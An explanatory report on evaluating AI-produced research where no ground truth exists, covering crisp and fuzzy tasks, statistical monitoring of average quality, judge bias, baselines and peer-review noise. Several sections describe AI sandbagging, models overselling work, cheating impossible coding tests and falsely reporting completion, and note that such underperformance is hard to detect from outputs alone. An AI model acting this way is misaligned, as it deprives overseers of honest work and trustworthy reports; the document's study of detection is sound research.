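# Missing ground truth for judging the quality of AI-produced research

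## Research work that has no answer key

AI systems now do a growing share of scientific research, including writing code for experiments and proposing which experiments to run. To judge whether that work is good, a person or program needs to compare it with a ground truth, meaning the correct answer to a question or the true quality of a piece of work, known independently of whoever is judging. The answer key to a school exam is a ground truth, but much research has no equivalent.

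A formal proof is about as close as research comes to having an answer key. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, he published the proof only as some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because a conventional printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that the argument follows from the axioms without gaps.

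A day later, the people who maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They gave four grounds: Lean's statement of the hypothesis is correct, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged 175,187 modules compiling without an error, with the main theorems resting only on Lean's three standard axioms. Human judgement was involved mainly in vetting Lean's statement of the hypothesis, which is a few lines that a person can read.

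Suppose an AI system has a month of computing time and proposes to use it to test whether a new training method makes language models more honest. A program can check that the code runs and the averages are right, but not that this was the right experiment to run. That depends on whether the test measures honesty or something that resembles it, whether an experiment using less computing time would have revealed as much, and whether the question was worth the month. Two experienced researchers may disagree on all three points, and they have no answer key to consult.

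### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The terms for this difference come from AI safety research, and their meaning has changed over the years. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) called a task "fuzzy" when no simple computer-generated signal was adequate for training a model to do it. She contrasted such tasks with the board game Go. The program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that the best human players could not reliably recognise as good, but it can still be trained because the rules determine who won. No comparable rules determine whether health advice is good. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, contrasted "fuzzy" with "crisp" in a 2024 essay. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats Leike's terms as the two ends of a spectrum and adds a further category.

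By their definitions, a task is crisp if people can verify its success and experts reliably agree on it. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Examples include deciding what a paper's findings imply and summarising a body of research for someone who has to act on it.

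A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues put most writing in the same group because, although its criteria are vague, human feedback on it is reliable enough to train a model. They reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their research examples is deciding how much a measurable stand-in, such as a score on an honesty test, reveals about the property that matters, such as honesty in use. Another is combining many results into a single estimate when those results share assumptions and may all be wrong together. Systematic flaws are a particular problem because adding judges helps when their errors are random, but only makes the wrong answer look better supported when they all lean the same way.

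Cotra distinguished work that a computer can score from work that it can't, whereas the newer distinction depends on whether people can score the work. Work that people can't score is the harder problem for anyone evaluating research, because asking an expert no longer settles how good the work is.

Most real research tasks combine parts that can be checked objectively with parts that depend on judgement. In automated red teaming, an AI system probes another for bad behaviour, and a checker can confirm the number of failures. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that the work also involves many judgement calls, including which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a given transcript and how to present the result. Confirming the count doesn't show that these judgements were sound.

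Published test scores help little in judging the fuzzy part of research. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, favour tasks that are easy to grade. These tasks also tend to make good training material, so models improve fastest at them. According to *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, benchmarks therefore tend to overestimate what models can do. The post's supporting observation, that models seem to do worse when people grade them by hand, is anecdotal. Leike's account of work at Anthropic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) still fits this pattern. He reports that Claude was writing almost all of the research code, whereas people still wrote most of it by hand at the start of 2025. He thought that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck.

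### What "quality" covers, and when the truth arrives

People may mean several things when they call a paper good. Some of these have no ground truth, and for the others it becomes available at different times.

| Dimension | What it asks | When a ground truth arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the claims true? | At once for a formal proof; after replication for most experiments; for some claims never |
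| Soundness of method | Could this method have told a true claim from a false one? | At once for bugs and arithmetic; for the design, only after people have tried other methods |
| Novelty | Has anyone done this before? | At once if an earlier version turns up; otherwise never with certainty |
| Significance | Does it change what others can know or do? | After years, sometimes never |
| Clarity | Can the intended readers follow it? | As soon as those readers have tried |

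A careless study can reach a true conclusion by luck, and a careful one can reach a false conclusion by chance, so later finding that a conclusion was right does not show that the method was sound. Replication has a similar limit, because a second team that repeats a flawed design will tend to repeat the flawed result, and the agreement will look like confirmation. A literature search can prove that a result is old, but it cannot prove that a result is new, because it may have missed earlier work.

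Significance takes the longest to judge, and the judgment can reverse over time. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists supposed light travelled. The idea was standard until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to drop it. In 1880, a reviewer would have been right to mark a paper down for assuming the aether existed, but most experts would have disagreed.

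Physics recovered because physicists kept testing the idea and its rivals. Repeated testing corrects errors well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well where they are not, as in psychology, according to Bowkis and colleagues. They add that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise, and that its members may be unable to tell at a given moment whether most of its findings are sound.

For some research, waiting for ground truth is dangerous. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, informs decisions about whether a new system is safe to release. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first evidence of the mistake may be the harm that the assessment was meant to prevent.

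Researchers disagree about how much alignment research lacks an answer key. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that a lot of it looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He worries mostly about conceptual work, which people can test only by thinking about it, and he considers that a weak test. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic and worry about experiments as well. Researchers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm, so every experiment measures a substitute, and someone must judge how far to trust the substitute. The disagreement is about how much judgement an ordinary experiment requires. The red-teaming example supports Bowkis and colleagues on interpreting results, but Carlsmith's optimism still largely holds for running experiments, where bugs and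 failed predictions do show up.

### When a correct paper is not enough

The organisers of STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, rewrote their rules for the 2027 meeting because they expect better proof checkers to leave much of the problem unsolved. The field is a good test case because its papers consist largely of theorems.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out the reasoning of the 99-member programme committee. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that advance or even solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Authors of such papers probably could not explain their result well or name the natural next steps. The committee also expected many more mediocre papers from people unfamiliar with the standards that researchers in the field had always used to filter their own submissions.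 It feared the volume of submissions too. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, while ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a single year.

The committee lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose how they used it. But each author may appear on at most five submissions, the papers are public and carry their authors' names, and every paper needs a video explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should run 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem and its relevance, why the results are interesting, the ideas behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. The presenter must be a listed author who is visible on screen. AI may not give the talk, but it may help with the slides.

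Apart from its coverage of the proofs, that is roughly what remains to be judged once correctness is settled. The committee had some trouble deciding how much the video talk should count. It describes the paper as the main thing under evaluation, but its instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. The committee calls the whole set of policies an experiment.

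The video provides evidence about how the work was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output, such as a textbook on string theory, from judging the process that produced it, such as the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A reader who knows that a colleague is competent and doing their best will reasonably accept arguments without checking them line by line. That assurance is harder to get with AI-produced work, so evaluators have to rely more on the output itself. An author who can explain the proof restores some of that assurance. But the fluency of a talk doesn't establish whether the result matters, since even a clumsy speaker may have written an important paper.

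The Riemann proof also shows the gap between knowing that a result is correct and understanding it. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had full confidence that the proof was correct. They ended their statement by saying they looked forward to the work of explaining its new ideas.

### Small shortfalls and their causes

Without ground truth, obviously bad work is easier to catch than diffuse underperformance, a small shortfall in quality spread over many outputs that each look acceptable alone. Imagine a laboratory whose AI system drafts 400 experiment plans in a year. Every plan is reasonable, but for most of them the system could have produced a somewhat more informative design. Reviewers approve each plan, and they are not negligent, because no plan deserves rejection. By the end of the year, the laboratory has learned less than it could have. A monitor that scans each step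 for something forbidden, or a referee who accepts or rejects one paper, misses this because such checks compare a single output with a threshold, and every output here passes. The shortfall appears only when the average is compared with a baseline, the quality to be expected if nothing were wrong. When the system deliberately performs below its ability, the shortfall is called sandbagging. Carlsmith lists it among the ways automated research could fail, for the case where an AI system capable of work at the level of top human experts withholds it.

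Intent is only one explanation for a flaw, and it often cannot be distinguished from the others by the output alone, because they can all produce the same text. For example, a system may omit the control experiment most likely to have weakened its conclusion because it could not have worked out that the control was needed. It may have been able to work this out but stopped early because its training had rewarded reports that look finished. It may also have left the control out on purpose.

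Carelessness in AI systems is well documented. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. That is one researcher's experience, but developers' own tests found similar behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite two tests from April 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples. The testers could count these false reports because any claim to have completed an impossible task had to be wrong. A claim of success on an open research question could be true or false, so it can't be checked this way.

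## Detecting a fall in average quality, and why it needs a baseline

The laboratory whose AI system drafts 400 experiment plans a year can use aggregate monitoring, which means looking for problems in the statistics of many outputs rather than in any single one. A judge (a person or a model) scores each plan from some period, and the laboratory raises an alarm if the mean score is too far below a baseline. Suppose the judge scores plans from 1 to 6, past plans averaged 4.2, and this year's plans average 3.9. The laboratory then has to decide whether chance could explain the gap of 0.3, and whether 4.2 was the right score to expect.

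### Control charts

Manufacturers have used control charts to distinguish real changes from chance for about a century, since Walter Shewhart introduced them. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes how surgeons have adapted the method to track complications. On a Shewhart chart, an inspector plots the result for each batch between two limits, set far enough apart that chance alone will rarely push a point outside them. When a point lands outside, someone looks for a cause. Shewhart's method is slow because nobody reads a result until the batch is complete, and it can miss a small fall that never pushes any one batch outside the limits.

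The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits small and lasting changes better. After each output, the monitor updates a running total S:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + (μ₀ − x_i) − k)

Here x_i is the newest score, μ₀ is the baseline, and k is a small allowance, usually half the fall the monitor is meant to detect. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. A persistent shortfall keeps adding to the total, while random highs and lows mostly cancel. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example using plain running sums of deviations from a target of 50. The sums stay near zero for the first seven samples, when the process mean is 50, and climb from the eighth, after the mean has shifted.

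A low limit catches a fall sooner but produces more false alarms. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the laboratory accepts one false alarm per 1,000 plans, or one every two and a half years, a standard approximation implies that the chart will catch a fall of 0.3 points after about 110 plans on average. That is fast, but the calculation assumes that the laboratory knows μ₀ exactly.

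Repeated checking without such a limit produces many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a routine that companies commonly use to monitor an AI judge. After every new observation, they test at the 5% level whether the gap between the judge's scores and human labels has changed. The routine gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each new test is another chance to be wrong. Li's monitor keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a fixed level however often anyone checks.

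Li also simulated a mild fall confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked the overall average never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately did, on the same budget. If the laboratory's system has become worse only at designing honesty tests, the yearly mean may hardly move. The drawback of tracking topics separately is that each topic has fewer outputs to average.

### How many outputs it takes

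In practice the laboratory has to estimate its baseline from a sample of older outputs, so it's comparing two uncertain averages. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual formula for planning such a comparison, here adapted to look only for a fall:

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)²/δ²

The number of outputs needed in each group is n, σ is the standard deviation of single scores, and δ is the fall to be detected. The value of z_α depends on how often the laboratory will tolerate a false alarm, and z_β on how often it wants to catch a real fall. A one-sided 5% test gives z_α = 1.645, and an 80% chance of catching the fall (its "power") gives z_β = 0.842. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.3:

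n = 2 × 2.25 × (2.487)²/0.09 ≈ 310

So the laboratory needs about 310 older plans and 310 new ones, and at 400 plans a year the new group takes nine months to fill. If it knew the baseline exactly, about 155 new plans would be enough. The required number grows with the inverse square of the fall, so detecting a fall of 0.15 would take about 1,240 plans per group, or three years' work. A fall of 0.3 is a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect by statistical convention. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calculates that a stricter two-sided test for an effect of that size needs 393 per group.

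These figures assume that every score is a separate piece of evidence. But 310 plans may come from a handful of projects and share one prompt template. If a project happens to suit the judge, all of its plans score well together. When the scores within a group have an average correlation ρ with one another, n of them carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent scores:

effective n = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

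At ρ = 0.05, a correlation too weak to notice by eye, the 310 plans provide only as much information as 310/16.45, or about 19, independent plans. The table shows how this changes the smallest fall that the same test would catch 80% of the time.

| Outputs per group | Smallest detectable fall, independent scores | Effective outputs at ρ = 0.05 | Smallest detectable fall at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
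| 100 | 0.53 | 16.8 | 1.29 |
| 310 | 0.30 | 18.8 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 19.6 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 20.0 | 1.18 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so extra plans of the same kind add almost no information. If an analyst overlooked the correlation, the test would give a false alarm about a third of the time instead of 5%.

Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out in the comparison. Factors that the plans in one group share with each other but not with the other group distort it, and spreading the sample across projects reduces this distortion. If plans correlate at 0.05 within a project and not at all between projects, 450 plans, ten from each of 45 projects, give as much information as 310 independent ones.

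The same arithmetic applies to adding judges. Averaging five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that pooling an AI judge's repeated answers added little when the errors were correlated.

### Bias that more data does not remove

A score can be written as a sum:

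score = true quality + judge bias + noise

Noise in the judge's scores varies from one output to the next, so averaging over more outputs reduces it. Bias shifts the scores in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't remove it. A bias of half a point on every output cancels when two models are compared, but a bias that favors one model distorts the comparison. Suppose the newer model's plans are truly 0.3 points worse, but the judge adds 0.3 points because of that model's prose style. The expected difference in scores is then zero, whether there are 310 plans or 310,000.

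Biases of about this size exist. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 ICLR submissions in both a confident and a cautious style while keeping the scientific content. All six AI reviewers scored the confident versions higher on average than the cautious ones, by 0.1 to 0.8 points on a 1–10 scale. Most of the difference seems to be a penalty for hedging, since every reviewer scored the cautious versions below the originals but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. A model that learned to hedge less could therefore gain points without doing better research, which is a concern because current systems often oversell their work.

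Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 on a 1–10 scale, though the model had done no new research. Rescaled to the laboratory's 1–6 range, the increase is 0.25, which is most of the fall the laboratory is trying to detect.

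Neither experiment had an answer key, so both had to assume that the rewriting left the substance unchanged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, avoided this problem by using test questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on the biology questions, but two AI judges estimated that it was 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. The margins of error around both estimates excluded zero, so a laboratory relying on either judge would have confidently concluded that Gemma was the worse model. The judges were much worse at recognizing both right and wrong answers from Gemma than from Qwen.

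Evaluators can correct for such a bias with a sample of human-labelled outputs, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, but they need human labels they can trust. An easier precaution is to hide who wrote what. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints, which carry no prose style. At equal quality, the models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's. Without authorship labels, the self-preference disappeared. Experiment plans are written in prose, however, so hiding the author removes the effect of the label but not the effect of the style.

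### Four possible baselines

Even with scores from an unbiased judge, the laboratory needs a baseline, meaning the scores it would have seen if nothing were wrong. It could plausibly get one from past human work, an earlier model, the same model on checkable tasks, or a second model on the same task.

**Past human work** is the natural standard for a system that has taken over a human job. But people chose their own projects and may have spent weeks on a plan that the system drafts in minutes, and the archive probably holds mostly plans that somebody thought worth keeping. The judge's taste in prose can also skew the comparison. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones, and the AI-written papers won 66% of head-to-head comparisons. That figure alone doesn't show whether the research was better or the reviewers just preferred the writing.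 Even a fair comparison would establish only that the system does as well as people did, and a system capable of much better work could do that while falling well short of its ability.

Outputs from the same laboratory's earlier model are a closer comparison, but the tasks will have changed, because people give harder work to a model they believe is better. If plans for easy problems average 4.5 and plans for hard ones average 3.5, raising the share of hard problems from 30% to 60% lowers the overall mean from 4.2 to 3.9, even though the system does as well as before on each kind.

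Surgeons have the same difficulty, since a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will lose more of them. They adjust for it by comparing each outcome with the risk predicted for that patient. The adjustment is imperfect even with good data. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, simulated more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart operations and found that a change in the mix of patients could almost double the number of false alarms on a chart that already adjusted for risk. Adjustment is harder for research than for surgery. Wittenberg's outcome was death within 30 days, which nobody has to judge, and the risk scores drew on recorded facts such as age and diabetes, whereas the difficulty of a research problem is a matter of opinion.

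The judge may also have changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of AI judges score the same set of machine-learning proposals. One update, from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6, made the judge more lenient by 0.33 standard deviations. With the laboratory's standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about half a point, enough to make a real fall of 0.3 points look like a rise of 0.2. After an update to another judge, Mistral-Small, 93% of the proposals received the same score, although the judge's written comments were still specific to each proposal. Recalibrating the scores cannot separate proposals that all received the same one.

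Li's remedy for drift is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Because the items never change, a change in their scores means the judge has changed. In Li's tests on chatbot answers, this method correctly identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs with a silent version update and in 110 of 120 runs with a switch to stricter instructions. It detects only changes since monitoring began, so if the judge was biased towards polished prose from the start, the gap between its scores and the human labels will stay the same.

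A laboratory that can still run the earlier model can more simply give it this year's tasks and have today's judge score both models' plans. This controls for both task mix and judge drift. The comparison can reveal a fall in quality, but if both models have the same shortfall, their averages will match and the shortfall will go undetected.

One possible baseline is the same model's performance on checkable tasks, which avoids differences between models. If a system writes experimental code as well as the best engineers but its experiment plans are mediocre, that gap is only weak evidence that it is holding back on the plans. An honest system would probably show the same gap, since models improve fastest on work that a program can grade. The two kinds of work are also scored in different units, and a 90% pass rate on coding problems implies no particular score out of 6 for a plan. The laboratory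 could use earlier models to estimate how the two scores usually relate, but it would have to trust the scores given to those models' plans.

A second current model can serve as a baseline. If both models do the same task and the same judge scores them on the same day, a difference in their scores can't be due to a change in the mix of tasks or to drift. But the models may differ in ability, and the judge may prefer one for reasons unrelated to quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. All eight favoured their own, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who had written them explained the effect. The laboratory should therefore choose a judge unrelated to either model. Agreement between the two models is also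 weak evidence of quality, because developers train their models on similar data and reward similar things, so both may have the same weaknesses.

The most defensible design probably combines two of these comparisons. The laboratory runs the earlier model and a second current model on this year's tasks, mixes their plans with the monitored system's, and has one version of an unrelated judge score them all without labels. The judge's taste in prose can still affect the scores, and the scores don't establish what the monitored system was able to do.

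### Ability and effort

Suppose the quality of a model's work is its ability multiplied by its effort, where effort means the share of its ability that goes into the work, for whatever reason. A new model is 20% more able than its predecessor but works at 83% effort, while the predecessor worked at full effort. Since 1.20 × 0.83 is almost exactly 1, their outputs have almost the same average quality. Comparing the two models therefore shows no fall, even though the quality of the new model's work is about a sixth lower than it could have been.

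Collecting more outputs won't separate the two quantities, because every output depends only on their product. A weaker model trying its hardest could produce as good a record as a stronger one holding back. To tell these cases apart, the laboratory needs an independent measure of ability on this kind of work, which it lacks for experiment plans. Developers face the same difficulty in risk reports, where they argue that their models are safe to use.

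Even when the correct answers are known, a model's outputs are a poor guide to whether it is underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of them trained to underperform on certain tests, and asked another team to identify those models. Relying mainly on transcripts and prompting, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained to underperform.

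Training was more informative. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, every underperforming model returned to full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been holding back, so a rise after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

Carlsmith has proposed a general version of this idea, the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis: if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, then, with rare exceptions, they can get the model to do it with existing training methods. The reasoning is that the model already has the knowledge and the check provides a training signal, so training should bring the knowledge out. If that's right, developers could find out what their models can do on checkable work and get much useful labour from models whose motives they don't trust.

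Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true. Training can only strengthen successes that occur, and if the model keeps failing at a task that people don't know how to do, they can't demonstrate a success for it. He therefore also distinguishes a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already do. The word "can" also needs a careful definition. If a model counts as able to do a task only when brief training gets it to do the task, the hypothesis is true by definition. One way to avoid this is to count a model as able if it would succeed after seeing a small set of demonstrations, whether or not anyone knows how to write them.

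Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't cover fuzzy research, which people can't reliably check. Training on human approval for such research would produce plans that look good to the people approving them. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related distinction between a model that hides a dangerous ability during a test and one that holds back on safety work such as alignment research. An overseer usually has to judge such safety work without a ground truth.

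The remaining hope is that training for full effort on checkable tasks would carry over to tasks that can't be checked. The evidence so far is discouraging. When Taylor and colleagues trained their models on demonstrations from tasks where the models were not underperforming, performance on the other tasks did not recover. But these models had been directly trained to underperform, and every test had clear right answers, so a model that held back for other reasons might respond differently. To tell whether such training had improved its experiment plans, the laboratory would have to compare plans written before and after, using the same judge with the same taste in prose.

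## Peer review and AI reviewers as a substitute for the truth

Comparing averages requires a judge, and science already has an established one in peer review, where researchers from the same field read a paper and recommend that a journal or conference accept or reject it. A laboratory could have such reviewers or another AI model score its AI system's work. Either way, the scores substitute for the true quality of the work, so the laboratory needs to know how closely they track it.

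### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 its programme chairs gave about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. The same chairs returned to the data seven years later, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on more papers and without telling the reviewers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

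| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Split decisions expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but another set of reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The 2021 rate of disagreement is slightly too low because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as cases of agreement, and excluding those papers raises it to 27%.

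When the 2021 chairs asked the senior reviewers involved about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close precedent that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed least on the top papers. One picked 29 for special prominence at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

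Even people who know the work well disagree about its quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors, and co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, an offset for the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. After they removed the offset, individual opinion accounted for about half of the variance. This is a serious problem for an author whose career depends on one decision, but less so for a laboratory comparing averages. If the part of the score that the two 2021 committees shared was quality, the laboratory would need about 1.7 times as many papers (1/0.59) to detect a given fall in average quality as it would with a noiseless judge.

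That calculation depends on a doubtful assumption. The experiments measured noise but not bias that the committees shared. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly, but their choices would still be wrong.

Noise also changes what people submit. NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments without any visible increase in inconsistency, but they have kept growing since. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) reports that ACL, a conference on language processing, drew more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. She argues that noisier reviewing gives people more reason to submit a sloppy paper and hope for luck.

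### AI-written papers in blind review

Some developers have used peer review to test whether AI systems can do research. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' agreement, the developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. Two of the three papers scored too low for acceptance. The other scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough, and the developers then withdrew it as they had arranged in advance.

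To get those three papers, the developers picked three of about 40 ideas the system had generated, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues write that they wanted to see whether the system could produce one paper that passed review, not how often it could. The bar was also fairly low. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the project, reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, three papers with an average chance each would get at least one acceptance 97% of the time.

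The successful paper also had a fault that its reviewers did not raise. They asked for a clearer rationale, tests on other types of neural network and more varied tasks. When the developers examined the code, they found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. A reviewer has little chance of noticing this overlap from four pages of text.

Zochi, a system built by the company Intology, passed a harder test. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* reports that the main conference of ACL 2025 accepted Zochi's paper on a method for getting language models to break their safety rules. ACL (2025) reports that the conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about a fifth. Intology says it submitted only this paper, so it had no rejected submissions. But its staff chose the paper because they thought it valuable enough to publish.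 They also made the figures, checked the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers.

Automatically written papers are cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In the 2021 NeurIPS figures, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, a developer who submitted ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. An acceptance is therefore informative about a system only alongside the number of papers it wrote and what happened to the rest. Kirgis and colleagues prefer to have researchers with an unpublished paper grade an AI system's attempt at the same question.

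### Judging a plan before anyone has run it

Reviewers of the laboratory's 400 experiment plans would also have the difficulty of scoring work that nobody had done yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much such scores change once the work is done.

In an earlier study, the group asked experts to score research ideas about language models, some written by people and others by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts scored the AI ideas higher. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within their preferred topics. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could adjust experimental details but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each idea.

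| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The overall score fell 1.3 points further, which is about 0.75 points on the laboratory's 1–6 scale, or two and a half times the drop the laboratory is trying to detect. A laboratory that had used past human plans as its baseline would have concluded that its system was ahead.

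The reversal after execution is less certain. The human ideas' lead is statistically significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as independent evidence. But each project received four or five reviews, and when these are averaged into one score per project, the lead could be due to chance.

Reviewers in the first round saw only the idea and often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". In the second round, reviewers had results to look at, and nearly all took them into account. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the first group had rarely mentioned. Some AI ideas were too ambitious for a small project. Six of them called for evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced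 this with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the findings.

The study is poor evidence about the quality of AI ideas today, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and all the ideas concerned prompting techniques. It is better evidence about the judges, because scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases, and negatively for the excitement scores of the AI ideas. A laboratory could guard against misleading early scores by carrying out a random sample of its plans and scoring the results, though at 100 hours per plan the sample would be small.

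### The dispute over AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can score every plan, and researchers commonly validate such reviewers by comparing their verdicts with human decisions. Lu and colleagues built a reviewer that combines five AI reviews into one decision, and tested it on past ICLR submissions, treating the conference's decisions as ground truth. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The AI reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, and human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also scored 66%.

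However, the errors went in opposite directions. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas the comparable human figure was 17%. A laboratory worried about overrated work would find the AI reviewer a much worse judge, despite the identical accuracy. Lu and colleagues then used the AI reviewer to show that their system's papers improved with each generation of models. The trend may be real, but conference decisions are too noisy a standard to establish that the scores rose because the research was better and not just because the writing was more convincing.

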